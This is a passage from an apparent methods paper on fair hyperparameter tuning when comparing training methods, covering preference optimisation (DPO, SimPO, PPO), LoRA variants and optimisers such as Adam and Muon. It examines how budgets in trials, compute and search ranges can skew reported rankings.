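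## Preference optimisation: more settings to sweep and different starting models

Papers on preference optimisation usually have a strong language model judge the results. In AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, the judge compares each answer from the trained model with one from a fixed baseline model. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard is similar but uses harder questions. An evaluation uses few enough resources that a group can try dozens of configurations, and the number it tries depends largely on how many settings the method has.

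### Settings that newer methods add

DPO has one setting of its own, β, and SimPO has two. If ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer y, the SimPO loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

where β is a scale and γ is the target margin. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, has a strength β and two weights, one for good answers and one for bad ones.

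With four learning rates and five values of every other setting, a full grid has 20 configurations for DPO, 100 for SimPO and 500 for KTO. If the scores behaved like random draws with the spreads used earlier, the best of SimPO's 100 scores would beat the best of DPO's 20 by about one point on average, even if the methods were equally good.

Most groups lack the compute to run the full grids, so they search in stages. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, give enough detail to count the trials. They first fixed the learning rate at 6×10⁻⁷ and varied the settings in the loss. For each method, they then tried four more learning rates with each of the two best configurations.

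| Stage | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in the loss | 7 values of β | 2 values of β × 6 of γ = 12 |
| Learning rates for the two best | 8 | 8 |
| Total trials | 15 | 20 |

(The paper's main text describes carrying only the best setting forward, which would make the totals 11 and 16.) With the same spreads, five extra trials add about 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two models that started from base versions of Llama and Qwen, and lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two that started from chat versions. The unequal number of trials can't explain gaps of 2.5 points or more.

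The search ranges are a bigger worry. DPO lost on both base models, and its best β there was 0.005, the lowest value in the grid, so it might have done better with a smaller β. On the chat models, where DPO won, its best β was inside the grid. Another explanation, from Pan and colleagues, is that the preferred and rejected answers differed more in length in the data for the base models, and SimPO corrects for length. Both explanations could be true, and a few more DPO trials at lower β would help to separate them. SimPO's range was also narrow, and its best β was the higher of the two values tried on all four models.

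Pan and colleagues were mainly testing a third method, Pre-DPO. It trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then trains the original starting model again with DPO, using the first result as the reference. On average, Pre-DPO scored 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than the method used in its first round. If its second round got the same 15 trials as DPO, the whole procedure used 30, because it also needs the best model from the first sweep. Under the normal model, going from 15 to 30 trials raises the expected best score by 0.31 standard deviations, so the standard deviation across settings would have to be about 8 points for the extra trials alone to produce the gain. Pre-DPO probably helps. A control in which DPO trained for twice as long did worse than Pre-DPO, but the list of chosen settings has no entry for that longer run, so it may have used the settings for the shorter one.

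### The starting model as a hidden hyperparameter

Sweeps for DPO rarely include the settings of the supervised stage that comes before it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, lowered only the learning rate of that stage, from the usual 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1×10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with the same settings as before. DPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 17.3 to 19.4 on Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 on Mistral. The supervised models themselves had improved by only 0.5 and 1.0 points, so a researcher looking at their scores would have seen little reason to prefer the lower rate.

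The change also affected the comparison between methods. On Mistral with the usual supervised stage, SimPO led DPO 22.6 to 11.7 on Arena-Hard, but with the lower rate, DPO led 21.6 to 14.9. On Llama, however, SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval grew from 6.2 points to 9.1. Using the same starting model for every method therefore does not necessarily make a comparison fair.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The models with the usual learning rate were checkpoints published by SimPO's developers, while Wang and colleagues trained the others with OpenRLHF. Part of the gain could therefore come from differences in software, which made a difference of several points in the supervised baselines that Limozin and colleagues repaired. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many learning rates they tried before choosing a different one for each of the two models.

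A second experiment avoids the software problem, since the same group trained all the models. Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary supervised loss with one that also limits how far the model moves from its starting point. On Mistral, this lowered the supervised model's score from 6.7 to 6.2, but raised the score of DPO trained from that model from 21.5 to 23.1. On Llama, the supervised score fell from 6.3 to 5.1 and the DPO score rose from 19.4 to 20.1. Choosing the supervised model with the highest score can therefore give DPO a worse start. The only sure way to tune the starting model is to run the preference stage from several candidates, which multiplies the size of the sweep.

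### How PPO lost to DPO and recovered

The older way to train on preferences is to fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which has many more settings than DPO. Early academic comparisons mostly favoured DPO, but Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and they looked for what made PPO work.

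Xu, Fu and colleagues found that three choices mattered most for PPO. They rescaled the advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected, to a similar size in every batch. They also used large batches and let the reference model slowly follow the trained model instead of keeping it frozen. With these changes, PPO beat DPO and the other methods in every comparison they ran, including difficult programming contests. PPO had lost earlier comparisons largely because researchers had tuned it poorly. They also found that DPO did worse when the answers in the preference data were unlike the model's own, and that more supervised fine-tuning on those data first helped, so the starting model mattered in this comparison too.

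Later studies mostly kept PPO or its relatives ahead, but by less. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, while better preference data added up to 8 points. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a form of GRPO, which omits PPO's value network, beat DPO on GSM8K by 58.0 to 49.1 with a 1.5-billion-weight model. Two close relatives of that algorithm reached only 39.6 and 5.2, compared with 31.2 for the model before training. A score of 5.2 means that the run broke, so, like PPO's early results, it can't show that the algorithm is bad.

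### Eight methods in one search space

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, made the most thorough attempt to tune preference methods alike. They trained eight methods in the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT, had originally combined the stages and had no strength setting β, so they separated the stages and added a β to both methods. For every method, they swept at least six values of β with up to four learning rates.

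The methods shared a search space but had different numbers of trials. The table shows the number of configurations listed for Llama 3.1 8B, the best AlpacaEval score from each sweep, and the mean of the best three scores.

| Method | Type of loss | Trials | Best score | Mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
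| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, even though the pairwise methods had 67 trials in total and the pointwise methods had 112, so extra trials can't explain the result. SimPO had only seven of the 67 because Gorbatovski and colleagues followed its developers' advice and used a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β for it on this model.

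The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO has the highest single score, so it would rank first in a paper that reported only the best run. But its lead over IPO is 0.07 points, and each score is uncertain by about 0.8. The scores of its three best configurations also vary a lot, and their mean is the lowest of the four methods. IPO, SimPO and DPO would all be safer choices for someone with a small tuning budget.

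Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between the types to limited model capacity. A pointwise loss also encourages the model to change the average score it gives to all the answers to a prompt, and a model with limited capacity then has less left for ranking them. The theory predicts no difference between the types on an easy summarisation task or with a smaller model on hard tasks, and they found little in either case. Most methods won more than 90% of the comparisons on summarisation. The theory is plausible, and the gap also appeared on Mistral 7B and, for mathematics, on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

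SimPO's extra setting enlarged its sweep in the mathematics experiments. A full grid of eleven values of β, six ratios of γ to β and four learning rates has 264 configurations, against 24 for DPO. SimPO still averaged less than DPO, with 28.9 against 30.2 on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 31.5 against 32.8 on the larger one. A larger sweep can't make up for a method doing worse across its range. SimPO's best β on both models was 20, the highest value in the main range, so higher values might have scored better.

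Differences in the starting model remain even after such careful tuning. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same two data sets, and SimPO beat DPO there by 13.1 to 10.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 10.6 for SimPO and 11.4 for DPO. One group had run the supervised stage for three epochs at 2×10⁻⁶ and the other for one epoch at 6×10⁻⁶, and they also used different search ranges and sampling settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues found directly that the amount of supervised data can reorder the methods. With only 3% of it, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO, though it came last of the eight with all the data. (All the methods got at least 95% of their full score from about a tenth of the data.)

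### Identical code with untuned settings

Li's study, which comes with a software framework called OXRL, controls the implementation instead of the tuning. The same code loads the model, feeds the data and runs the evaluation for every method, so supervised and preference methods differ only in the loss. Li trained eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, with data from GSM8K. In a second experiment, Li trained 20 versions of preference optimisation, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-weight model with five seeds each. The whole study took about 235 hours of GPU time. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, about 66 times as much, and their sweeps account for a good part of the difference.

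Li did not tune the methods separately, explaining that people often use default settings and that separate sweeps for 20 variants would have been very large. The settings table lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method and β = 0.1 for all the preference methods shown, including SimPO. But SimPO uses β differently. Its loss pushes the average log-probability of the preferred answer to exceed that of the rejected answer by roughly γ/β. With Li's γ of 0.5, that gap is 5, so a typical token of the preferred answer would have to be about 148 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. In Pan and colleagues' tuned settings, γ/β was between 0.4 and 0.56, which requires a factor of 1.5 to 1.75.

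That makes it hard to accept the one significant difference Li found among the variants. SimPO scored 38.2 on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.8. Based on these scores, this experiment appears to have used the same SimPO settings as the main one, so the result is evidence about SimPO with an extreme margin.

Eleven of the other 18 variants had higher averages than DPO, and ORPO led by 4.1 points. Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 19 to allow for the number of comparisons, so with five runs per method and a spread as large as DPO's, a variant would have to win by about six points to pass. Li claims that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but it had almost no chance. The experiment doesn't show that no variant beats DPO. It shows that any advantage of these variants at default settings is probably modest, and that five seeds can't identify which of them have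 one.

The seeds were also a problem because the component that shuffles the training examples used its own default seed whatever seed Li gave the run, so supposedly independent runs were often identical. Li found and fixed this, then retrained the five main methods at 1.5 billion weights with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order, though SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to 38.7. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy listed for every variant.

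The study's main finding is that the ranking changes with model size. The table gives GSM8K accuracy. Strict scoring requires the answer in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
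| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO goes from last to first under strict scoring, but it is fourth of five under flexible scoring, where DPO leads. Much of its rise therefore comes from format, as Li acknowledges. Supervised fine-tuning fell behind at 7 billion weights, but the learning rate could explain much of that. Li trained this model with LoRA, still at 10⁻⁶, a rate that had left LoRA far below its peak in experiments by He and colleagues. Li found that LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at 3 billion weights, but used the same low rate for both, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher rate would have helped LoRA.

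Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, far less than the size of the model does. That may be right for well-tuned methods, and the narrow spread among Gorbatovski and colleagues' pairwise methods also suggests this. But running every method with the same code doesn't ensure that their settings are equally good. Li's scores show only which method does best at these particular defaults, which for SimPO were not its developers' defaults.

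### Methods with no settings of their own

One reply to the growing grids is to design a method with nothing extra to tune. SimPER, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), uses the loss

$$e^{\ell(y_l)}-e^{\ell(y_w)}$$

where ℓ is again the average log-probability per token. Each term is the typical probability that the model gives to a token of the answer, so training raises it for the preferred answer and lowers it for the rejected one. There is no β, no margin and no reference model. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues reported that SimPER beat existing methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

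Removing the settings from the loss makes a sweep smaller, and a win with fewer trials is more convincing. But the learning rate, batch size, training length and starting model still have to be chosen. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweeps, the best learning rate ranged from 3×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ depending on the method and model.

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which in effect fixed it at 1 in the versions that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3, and it raised ASFT's win rate on summarisation by 43 points. Some of these gains come from running more trials, since the comparison was between the best result from a whole grid and the best learning rate at β = 1. But extra trials can't explain anywhere near 43 points, so the original methods had used a poor value of β.

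The same test would work for SimPER. Multiplying ℓ by a β inside both exponentials gives a family of losses that includes SimPER at β = 1. If a sweep over β on several models found nothing better than 1, that would support the claim that SimPER needs no tuning. Even if another value did better, SimPER would still be a good method for someone who can do only a few runs. SimPER also puts the two answers in separate terms, so it is a pointwise method in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sense, and they found such methods weaker on mid-sized models.

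### What the developers of Apertus 1.5 tuned

Model developers sweep settings to get a good model, rather than to compare methods as research papers do. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes sweeps of this kind for a family of open models from Swiss universities, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues began with standard DPO on the earlier 8-billion-weight Apertus model, in 60 runs covering every combination of four learning rates, five values of β and three batch sizes. They scored each run by its average over 16 benchmarks. The best run reached 51.9, against 47.8 for the supervised model it started from, and the ten best were within half a point of one another.

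Despite that narrow range, the ten runs differed widely on individual benchmarks. Their AlpacaEval scores varied from 31.4 to 44.4, and their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, varied from 56.7 to 66.3. The run with the highest AlpacaEval score had the lowest IFEval score. Researchers who chose a configuration on AlpacaEval alone would have picked a different winner and would not have noticed its low IFEval score.

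The team then tried a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the answer's length, as SimPO does. The best of its 22 runs averaged 53.4, 1.4 points better than the best of standard DPO's 60. The difference is probably real, because the larger sweep would normally favour standard DPO. The best β was at first the highest in the grid, 25, so the team added 50 and 100, and both did worse. The Pre-DPO search did not check DPO's range in this way. The best learning rate was also at the top of its range, so the team tried a rate five times higher on a newer model, which changed the average by at most 0.1 points.

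These runs also show a weakness of searching in stages. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only β = 25 improved on the supervised model, while at 10⁻⁷ four values of β did. Pan and colleagues fixed the learning rate first, but reduced the risk of discarding the best β by keeping two values for the next stage.

The online DPO settings that worked best on the 8-billion-parameter model failed on the 70-billion-parameter one. In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training. The smaller model did best with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, but on the larger model these settings cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided this and raised the overall average from 46.3 to about 49. A comparison that reused the smaller model's settings would have made online DPO look seriously harmful.

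The best way to combine the methods also depended on the starting model. Starting from one intermediate 8-billion-parameter model, a mixture of online training and fixed pairs scored 55.5, against 54.6 for online training alone. The mixture had no advantage when training started from the four final candidates, so the team used only online training. On the 70-billion-parameter model, fixed pairs alone scored 56.1, against 55.6 for the mixture and 55.5 for online training alone. The team changed its recipe because of differences of half a point, which could easily be noise.

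The scores in these sweeps can't be compared with those from other papers, or even with the report's own final results. During the sweeps, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged AlpacaEval and Qwen3.5-27B judged Arena-Hard, while GPT models judged the stages of the finished models. The benchmarks and the models being trained also changed, and Xu, Turki and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within a single table. An AlpacaEval score of 37.7 for Apertus and one of 26.8 for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B therefore don't show which model is better. Changing the judge can change a score by more than the difference between methods, which is another reason not to copy a baseline's score from earlier work.

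## Matching tuning budgets: trials, compute and search ranges

Li ran every preference method with the same settings, which left SimPO with an extreme margin. Using one learning rate for all methods favours whichever method it suits. Researchers often match settings anyway because it takes little work and seems fair.

### Identical settings for every method

*CERA* (Chen, 2026) carefully matches settings across the methods it compares. It proposes a change to LoRA called CeRA. LoRA multiplies a layer's input x by two small matrices, giving BAx, while CeRA applies a nonlinear function to Ax before multiplying by B, so it can learn more than a linear correction. Chen trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 100,000 mathematics problems with LoRA, DoRA and CeRA, using the same three ranks and four learning rates for each, and tested every model on 500 algebra problems. CeRA scored at least as high as LoRA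 in 10 of the 12 combinations of rank and learning rate.

Chen relies on that count more than on the gap between the best runs. Two runs at different learning rates differ in more than the method, so comparing them can mislead. A lead across most of a grid is also harder to get by luck than one high score. And since Lee and colleagues had shown that the gaps between earlier LoRA variants closed after tuning, Chen wanted evidence that didn't depend on a single tuned gap. The paper prints the whole grid, so readers can make either comparison. These are the percentages of problems solved at rank 128:

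| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 13.4 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| DoRA | 11.2 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| CeRA | 15.6 | 21.6 | 18.0 | 22.0 |

CeRA beats LoRA by 8.6 points at a learning rate of 10⁻³, but by only 1.0 at 3×10⁻⁴, where LoRA does best. When each method uses its own best rate, CeRA leads by 1.4 points. DoRA trails LoRA by 4.8 points at 3×10⁻⁴ and leads it by 4.2 at 5×10⁻⁴, so a paper that compared them at one shared learning rate could have reported either result.

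CeRA's average lead over LoRA is 2.0 points across all 12 combinations and 1.2 points (23.6 to 22.4) between the best model of each. Those two models disagreed on 112 of the 500 problems, with CeRA alone solving 59 and LoRA alone solving 53, a split that chance could easily produce. CeRA led in 10 of the 12 combinations, and Chen gives that count a p-value of about 0.019. But the test assumes independent comparisons, and these share the same test problems and training data. The count also gives full weight to learning rates that nobody who had seen the sweep would choose for LoRA.

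The two methods also use different scaling settings. LoRA multiplies its correction by 32 divided by the rank, which is 0.5 at rank 64 and 0.0625 at rank 512, while CeRA always multiplies its correction by 1. At rank 512, the same change to the small matrices can therefore alter CeRA's output up to about 16 times as much as LoRA's. Chen lists this difference as a limitation.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that giving every optimiser the same search space assumes that settings with the same name should take similar values, which is often false. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, notes that good learning rates for the optimisers Adam and Nesterov momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude. It recommends tuning such settings separately for each method and fixing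 a setting only if the researcher accepts a narrower conclusion.

Comparing methods at matched settings shows only what happens when someone swaps the method and changes nothing else. CeRA does well by this measure, since its best learning rate was the same as LoRA's at ranks 64 and 512. For a claim that one method is better in general, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful standard, that every algorithm should get a comparable opportunity to perform well.

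### Trials or GPU-hours

Whether methods get equal tuning budgets depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or compute. Suppose that one run takes 1 GPU-hour for supervised fine-tuning, 2 for DPO and 6 for an offline reinforcement learning method. A group could give each method 24 trials or 72 GPU-hours, and either way the whole study would use 216 GPU-hours. The last two rows of the table show how far each method's best score would exceed its average if the scores for all three were normally distributed with the standard deviation of 1.5 points used earlier.

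| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per run | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| GPU-hours for 24 trials | 24 | 48 | 144 |
| Trials in 72 GPU-hours | 72 | 36 | 12 |
| Best score above average, 24 trials each | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Best score above average, 72 GPU-hours each | 3.58 | 3.18 | 2.44 |

Giving each method the same number of trials favours the one that uses more compute per trial. Offline reinforcement learning then gets six times the compute of supervised fine-tuning, and the results table would not show this. A designer can also gain an advantage under this rule by putting more compute into each trial, for example by training in two rounds. If the methods get equal compute instead, the one that uses less per trial has the advantage because it gets more trials. With 72 trials to offline reinforcement learning's 12, supervised fine-tuning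 would lead by 1.1 points on average even if the two were equally good.

Some groups follow an unstated third rule and try the same number of values for each hyperparameter. This favours the method with the most hyperparameters, as SimPO's full grids did.

Equal compute suits a reader who wants the best model from a fixed amount of hardware, while equal trials suit a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm learns more from the same data, however much compute it uses. A group that uses random search can answer both questions with one set of runs, because it can estimate the expected best score for any smaller budget. Here it would need 72 trials of supervised fine-tuning, 36 of DPO and 24 of offline reinforcement learning. These would take 288 GPU-hours, a third more than either rule alone. If both rules give the same ranking, the group doesn't need to choose between them.

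The ranking of two optimisers can depend on whether they are compared at equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon, a newer optimiser, with AdamW, the usual choice, on two small language models and two image classifiers. Each optimiser got 23 candidate configurations per task. When both had processed the same amount of data, Muon's validation loss, averaged over the training run, was lower on all four tasks. When both had trained for the same time, AdamW was ahead by 3.4% and 7.0% on the two language models. Muon processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, so its 23 trials would take two to three times as long.

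Measured time depends partly on the quality of the code. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon, and a variant with an update that needs less computation cut training time on one language model by 22% while making the loss only 0.7% worse. A comparison by GPU-hours should therefore report the software, the hardware and the time each method actually used, since a method can exceed its nominal limit, as Zhang and Zhao found with Orcetra.

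The size of the budget can matter as much as the unit. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) describes a language-model training method that by default uses 23.7% more compute than ordinary training, and compares several variants at equal compute. The full method had the lowest average score at 0.8 of its default budget and the highest at 1.0 and above, because a small budget left too little ordinary training after its extra steps. A comparison at a single budget would have shown only one of those results.

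The compute budget should also cover whatever a method needs before its own sweep starts. If the group spends 24 of its 72 GPU-hours finding a good supervised model for DPO to start from, 48 remain, and DPO gets 24 trials instead of 36. For offline reinforcement learning, the group also has to set a limit on live episodes, since extra GPU-hours can't replace them.

### Choosing the search ranges

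Two methods can get equal trials and equal compute and still get unequal chances, because one has a better range to search. The standard example concerns Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. Adam changes each weight in proportion to

$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. The small number ε is there to prevent division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 10⁻⁸. If ε is instead much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight and the update becomes (α/ε)·m. That is momentum, an older and simpler optimiser, with a learning rate of α/ε. A sweep that includes large values of ε, with α raised to match, therefore includes something very close to momentum, so Adam should lose to it only if the search is too short or unlucky.

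Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that a well-known result depended on the search range. They repeated a 2017 experiment that trained an image classifier with Adam and two simpler optimisers, plain gradient descent (SGD) and a form of momentum called heavy ball. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam had the lowest test accuracy. When they also tuned Adam's ε, all three performed about equally. A significance test would not have prevented the mistake, because the gap in the first comparison was larger than the random variation. The gap came from the search range, so repeating the runs with new seeds would have reproduced it.

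As a defence, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who has a time budget t and may choose any acceptable search range and any seeds. A researcher's procedure is unsafe if the demon could lead them to conclude that A beats B and could also lead them to the opposite conclusion. A safe researcher accepts a conclusion only when the evidence supports it and the demon could not have produced evidence for the opposite within time t.

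Their practical version uses random search. The researcher runs K×R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe when

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

The parameter γ limits how much two acceptable search ranges may differ, so that no configuration is more than e^γ times as likely under one range as under another. Suppose the demon can run 1,000 trials and each group has 10. If γ is 0.1, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If γ is 0.5, the researcher needs 1,220 trials, more than the demon can run.

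The guarantee is useful only when researchers already agree closely on the range. If one range contains values that another excludes, γ is infinite and the theorem gives no protection. This happens in the dispute about Adam, where one side fixed ε and the other varied it. Somebody has to decide beforehand which ranges are acceptable, and Cooper and colleagues say any defence depends on that choice.

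For their own test, they relaxed the rule to a vote. They ran 200 random trials of each optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of the results, and counted how often a sample supported each conclusion. SGD did not beat Adam in 78.8% of the votes, and heavy ball did not in 83.2%. At a threshold of 75%, the procedure rejects the old claim that SGD and heavy ball beat Adam, but at 90% it reaches no conclusion about either. Such caution is reasonable when the optimisers perform so similarly, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

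A simpler protection is to check whether the best configuration is near the edge of the search range. If it is, Google recommends widening the range and running another study. Akhtar and colleagues included this step in their budget. They tried 23 candidates for each of the two optimisers, with 12 from an initial grid, six from an extension at the edges and five from a final check of extreme values. The learning rates they finally chose were all inside the range.

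Chen's sweeps show what can happen without an extension. On a 1-billion-weight Llama model at rank 512, the perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) was:

| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.62 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| CeRA | 2.39 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.29 |

CeRA wins in every column, and by 0.12 when each method is at its best learning rate. But LoRA was still improving at the highest learning rate, while CeRA peaked at a lower one. LoRA's small multiplier at high rank would explain why it needs larger steps. A few more LoRA runs above 10⁻³ might close part of the gap.

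Widening every search range spreads the trials more thinly. Suppose that a method works well only within a band half an order of magnitude wide, and that one researcher searches a single order of magnitude around it while another searches three. If both sample at random on a log scale, each trial has a one-in-two chance of landing in the band for the first researcher and a one-in-six chance for the second. With five trials, the first finds the band 97% of the time and the second 60%. The second would need 19 trials to do as well. Knowing roughly where to look therefore saved the first researcher 14 trials, which a count of the trials in the formal sweep would leave out.

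An established method often has this advantage, since its default settings come from years of other people's runs. But old defaults can also mislead, as when researchers trained LoRA with learning rates that suited full fine-tuning. A method's inventors usually know its good range better than anyone else. Choi and colleagues ran a broad first search for each optimiser before setting its final range, and published most of the earlier ranges. They acknowledge that past experience shaped their first guesses, and that the effort behind that experience is hard to quantify.

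A workable rule is to choose every method's search range by the same procedure, on tasks outside the comparison. For example, researchers could run the same number of broad pilot trials for each method on a separate data set, then search around the best third of that method's trials. They would count the pilot trials towards each method's budget and add its published defaults as one extra configuration.

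### The tuner, the stopping rule and uncounted runs

Many groups use an adaptive tuner, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones. This is often the quickest way to find one good configuration, but it has two drawbacks for comparing methods. The tuner has its own settings, which may suit one method better than another. And because each trial depends on earlier ones, the group can't reshuffle the trials to estimate what a smaller budget would have found. Teja S and colleagues chose random search for both reasons. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) compared search strategies and found that only random sampling gave reliable estimates of a method's best and average performance when compute was limited. Google prefers to explore with quasi-random search, which spreads points more evenly than independent draws, and recommends an adaptive tuner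 only after exploration.

The stopping rule must be set before the sweep starts. Suppose two methods are equally good, the baseline gets 24 trials, and the new method's inventors keep running it until it is ahead or has had 72 trials. The new method finishes ahead 75% of the time, because it can have 72 of the 96 possible trials, compared with 50% if each method gets 24.

A tuning budget also needs a rule for failed runs. Choi and colleagues kept searching until they had a fixed number of trials that had not diverged. That is sensible for finding each optimiser's best score, but it gives extra trials to a method that often diverges. If 40% of a method's runs diverge, getting 50 successful ones takes about 83 attempts. For a user who has to spend compute on every attempt, the budget should include the failed runs.

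Stopping every run after the same number of epochs favours a method that learns quickly over one that starts slowly but ends with better results. Teja S and colleagues therefore stopped each run when its validation loss had levelled off for more than two epochs, or when it reached a maximum length. A group that does this should count the compute each run used, because the runs will differ in length.

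The hardest runs to count are those from the method's development. Its inventors may have trained it dozens of times while fixing bugs and choosing the design, often on the same validation data later used for the comparison. The baseline had no such phase. Cooper and colleagues define a log that records everything needed to reproduce a sweep, including its code, seeds, search ranges and total time. A group can keep such a log from the first day of a project and report the number of development runs beside the formal budget. If nobody kept count, a rough estimate is better than none. The best protection against the effect of uncounted development runs is to test on tasks the inventors never saw during development. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, which tests each entry on eight known tasks and eight held-out ones.

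### Does the cost of tuning belong to the method?

Teja S and colleagues think that an optimiser that does well after a little tuning is much more useful in practice than one that does slightly better after a lot. They tested several optimisers on nine tasks, keeping each optimiser's search ranges the same across tasks. At small budgets, variants of SGD were about 20% behind a version of Adam with only the learning rate tuned, and at large budgets about 10% behind. Tuning all four of Adam's settings gave worse average results than tuning the learning rate alone on every classification task until the budget reached 16 trials. Even at large budgets, full tuning remained 2% to 3% behind across all the tasks. The conclusions were the same when they measured budgets in computing time. However, one update takes about the same time for all of their optimisers, so the choice of unit mattered less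 than it would in a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with offline reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues instead model a careful practitioner who tunes everything, with 10, 50 or 100 trials depending on the task. With this much tuning, a more general optimiser never did worse than a special case of itself, and on one language-modelling task Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed. A ranking from five trials is of little use to well-funded users who will tune a method properly anyway, and it may give a low rank to the method that would have worked best for them.

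These results seem to conflict: one study found that tuning all of Adam's settings usually wasn't worthwhile, and the other found that it never hurt. The search ranges explain much of the difference. Choi and colleagues chose a separate range for each task and found afterwards that fewer than 20 trials would often have been enough, but those trials depended on earlier runs that had located the range. Teja S and colleagues also had uncounted runs. They derived their ranges from a broad random search, keeping the configurations that came within 20% of the best result, and left this search out of the budget because others could reuse the ranges. The search used the benchmark suite that supplied most of their test tasks. Neither study measured how much tuning a newcomer would need on an unfamiliar task.

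Teja S and colleagues show which method does best on a limited budget, and Choi and colleagues show which has the highest peak performance. AlgoPerf has a separate track for each question. In the external-tuning track, entrants supply one search range for all tasks, and the organisers run five trials from it on each task. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the score is the time the fastest trial takes to reach a target, so the time spent on the other four trials doesn't count. In the self-tuning track, time spent on tuning counts towards the score. The first competition allowed these entries three times the running time of the external track, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gives the allowance as 1.5 times. The same paper describes external tuning as a measure of peak performance, but five trials are far fewer than the 25 to 50 that Omi and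 colleagues recommend, so a method with many sensitive settings may not get near its peak.

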